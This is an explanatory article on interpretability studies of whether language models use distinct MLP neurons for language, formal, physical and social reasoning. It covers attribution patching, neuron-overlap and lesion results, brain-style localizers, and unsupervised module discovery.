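- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Neuroscientists have linked each domain to its own network of regions in the human brain, although nobody has checked many of the individual tasks against brain recordings.

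### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, two prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each model, Han and colleagues used only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly, and dropped any task where these made up fewer than 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

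Copying one neuron's activity at a time from one prompt's run into the other's, as Nainani did in small MLPs, would take far too long here, because these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons in their MLP layers. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of copying for all of them at once:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer grows as the neuron's activity increases. The whole calculation takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

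Suppose a neuron has activity 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb scores 0. A neuron with activity 10 on both prompts also scores 0, however much the model depends on it. The score is an estimate because it assumes that each extra unit of a neuron's activity has the same effect.

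Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token (word or piece of a word) before the answer and added them up over all the pairs in a task. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### How much do the tasks share?

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either set. The table gives the averages over the six models. It also gives the results of a lesion experiment that replaced one task's neurons and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks.

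| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In every model, the neurons used for tasks in the same domain overlapped 3.5 to 5.9 times as much as those used for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone produced groups that largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one). The domains mostly used the same middle and late layers, but different neurons within them. Only language also had many neurons in the early layers.

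An overlap of 12.9 per cent is smaller than it may sound. For two sets of equal size, it means that they share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so more than three quarters of a task's top neurons are missing from the set for a typical task in the same domain. The evidence therefore doesn't point to one block of neurons that handles, say, all physical reasoning. Tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent, which is still nearly sixty times what two random sets would share. (Random sets are an easy comparison, since important neurons are concentrated in certain layers.)

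Language models used overlapping neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words. By contrast, the small networks of Csordás and colleagues learned the same addition twice when the inputs and outputs were separate. A language model uses the same input and output for both versions of a problem, which should make it easier to reuse neurons.

### What happens when the neurons change?

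To lesion a model, Han and colleagues ran it on one task's original prompt but set the top neurons from a different task to the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

Language shows a clear double dissociation. Replacing language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.5 points, and replacing the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Replacing social reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 points on the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Replacing neurons from other domains also lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points.

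The overall figure of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counts equally, the average fall is 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them.

This kind of lesion also does more than remove a neuron's contribution, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared it with setting the neurons to their average activity or to zero:

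| Domain | Alternative activity | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The numbers are drops in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain. With the two gentler lesions, accuracy in other domains fell by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the damage was still selective. These neurons can steer the answer, but the model kept most of its ability without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Han and colleagues did not test whether the selected neurons would be sufficient by themselves.

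They suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. Brains may also specialize to save energy, but a language model's training doesn't penalize it for activating more neurons. The experiments support the point about energy better than the one about interference, since none of them varied the amount of interference.

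### Could the prompts alone explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77 per cent of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in the other domains, mostly because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. The model used different neurons for language and reasoning, but the neurons it used for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly distinct.

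This is good evidence that the prompts and the method don't produce the four groups in every model. It is weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning and not just subject matter. If a model's output barely changes between two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure, and its ranking of the neurons may be mostly noise. GPT-2 also differs from the large models only in degree. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 times in the two least modular large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

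A second control measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. Grouping the tasks by these measures recovered the domains less well than grouping them by neurons. The best measure used SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. The measure that used Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings scored 0.04.

Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. The extra overlap was 0.14 standard deviations when prompt similarity was measured with SBERT, and 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder measures. Some of the overlap therefore probably comes from shared meaning.

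The format of the tasks may also matter, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case and a short answer. Neurons that handle this format could be mistaken for neurons specialized for physics. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, so comparing them with the physical tasks would show how large this effect is.

### What minimal pairs leave out

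A minimal pair highlights whatever differs between its two prompts. In three of the four logic tasks, the only change is from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?", so the model has to draw the same conclusion from the same premises. Neurons that represent the conclusion may therefore score close to zero, while neurons that register "right" or "wrong" score highly.

In the same way, the results can omit components that every task needs. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. If their activity is the same for both prompts in a pair, attribution patching gives them a score of zero even if the model would fail without them. The analysis also leaves out attention heads and the activity of MLP neurons on earlier words.

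Choosing more neurons reveals more sharing:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains part of the trend, but the lesions also became less selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5 per cent lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. The separation is therefore strongest among the few neurons with the highest scores, and a task may also rely on many neurons that it shares with many other tasks.

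### Circuits that can do the whole task

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a part of the model sufficient to perform each task. They compared "formal" tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with "functional" ones, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple. Their formal tasks belong to Han and colleagues' language domain, not to formal reasoning. They tested five tasks of each kind, plus a reversed version of the capitals task, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

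For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They used a version of attribution patching that calculates the gradient at several points between the two prompts, because the simpler version is often inaccurate. They then kept the fewest top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from the alternative prompt. The resulting circuits contained 0.7 to 3.0 per cent of the connections on average, depending on the task.

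They compared circuits by overlap and by *cross-task faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit can recover. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Overlap does not reveal a clear language module, since two grammar tasks share hardly more connections than a grammar task and a reasoning task. Faithfulness does separate the two kinds of task, and an algorithm that grouped tasks by this measure put all the formal tasks together. Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovered only 11 per cent of the performance on another formal task.

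Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between MLPs, throughout the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because two tasks can use the same MLP layer but different neurons inside it. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is also close to the 1.4 that Han and colleagues found with the top 5 per cent of neurons, although Hanna and colleagues counted connections rather than neurons. Both sets of results are consistent with each kind of task having some neurons of its own and also depending on a large shared part of the model.

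### Borrowing a test from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions with a *localizer*, which compares brain activity during a task with activity during a similar task that doesn't require the ability being studied. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models. The researchers presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the units that responded most reliably to the sentences. Setting the top 1 per cent of these units to zero left five example models unable to continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly, while zeroing random units did no visible harm. Across ten models, zeroing as little as 0.125 per cent clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

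Results for reasoning were mixed. A localizer that compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic found specialized reasoning units in only three of ten models. Another compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which require similar logic but no thinking about minds. It found specialized units for social inference in only four of the ten.

The language units also did not meet the double-dissociation test for a separate module. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them cannot understand a question, so it fails at any task given in words. The language neurons of Han and colleagues hardly affected other domains, probably because the two groups used methods that select different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds any units that respond to meaningful text. Han and colleagues compared "key" with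 "keys", which finds the neurons that determine the form of a verb.

Hanna and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation for the damage. A few units in language models have activity up to 20 times that of others in the same layer, and disturbing them harms the whole model. A localizer may select these units, while a random sample would usually miss them. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that accounts for each unit's variability, so large activity alone would not put a unit at the top. Random units with equally large activity would be a better control than units drawn from the whole model.

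Reasoning localizers also performed poorly in larger models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the 1 per cent of units that a localizer selected did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units lowered accuracy most. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also lowered accuracy on social tasks more than zeroing the units selected for social reasoning did.

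These failures may be due more to the localizers than to the models. The social localizer uses only ten stories of each type, and a unit can respond to a difference without affecting the answer. The choice of unit may matter too. Both studies examined the output of each layer, where a function can easily be spread over many coordinates, as Saha and colleagues found for syntax and meaning. Han and colleagues examined the neurons inside the MLPs, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

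Within grammar, localizers have given more consistent results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. It found that different types of agreement share units and that the units the localizers selected help the models perform the tasks. The boundaries of the social domain are less certain. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models combine reasoning about other people's minds with working out what a speaker means, and the latter could also count as a language skill.

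AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, assigned the units of a model positions on a sheet and fine-tuned it so that nearby units would respond alike. They then used localizers, which compare responses to two conditions, and found clusters for language, difficult arithmetic and reasoning about minds. Selectivity, the difference between the average responses to the two conditions divided by the spread of the responses, was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for minds. Language also gave the clearest results in the earlier localizer work. Because the fine-tuning rewarded spatial clustering, these results are not evidence that ordinary training produces such clusters.

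### Finding modules without choosing the tasks

All of these studies began with a list of abilities. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and prompts into groups at the same time, without using labels for the prompts. Their method looks for K modules, each a set of neurons paired with a set of prompts, and maximizes

average activity of neurons on their own module's prompts × balance between module sizes

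The size of a module is its number of neurons times its number of prompts, and the balance is the harmonic mean of the sizes. Two modules of size 100 have a balance of 100, while modules of 190 and 10 have a balance of 19. Without the balance factor, the algorithm could put nearly everything into one module. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module where it raises the score most, does the same for each prompt, and repeats until nothing moves.

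Yu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. To check the modules, they trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt as one of seven types, such as coding, translation or writing, from the average activity of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best alternative clustering. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4 and 79.1 per cent. Random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

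The modules therefore indicate the type of prompt, but only slightly better than the groups from standard algorithms do. In the model with 3 billion parameters, a programming module found with K = 10 split into more specific modules with K = 20, such as ones for code analysis and systems programming. Neurons in the modules for mathematics and code tended to be in later layers than neurons in the modules for retrieving information.

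The method can't show that a model's functions are separate, because it puts every neuron in exactly one module even if the neuron takes part in several. Yu and colleagues also did no lesion experiments. A neuron that responds to words common in computer code would help the classifier recognize a coding prompt, even if the model doesn't need that neuron to write code.

### Are neurons with the same function connected to each other?

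Han and colleagues selected neurons by function, so their results don't show whether the neurons for one domain also form a cluster in the wiring. No published study appears to have tested this.

*Distributed Specialization* (2025) comes closest to linking function with wiring, in a study of neurons that help language models predict rare words. These neurons are scattered across an MLP layer but act together, and their weights have a different statistical structure from those of random neurons. Neither finding shows how strongly the neurons are connected to each other. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that weights can predict some interactions between attention heads. But in the models that Li and colleagues studied, strongly connected heads were not generally active together, so shared function does not reliably predict wiring.

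The missing test would be a fairly simple comparison of connection strength in pairs of neurons from the same domain, pairs from different domains, and random pairs from the same layers. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no direct connections, but Wang's measure of connection strength works for neurons in different layers. For single neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction the earlier neuron writes to the shared stream and the direction the later one reads. The comparison would have to be statistical, because ordinary models don't have the few, traceable connections of weight-sparse transformers. It would also miss indirect routes through attention heads, which a model needs whenever one word affects how it processes another.
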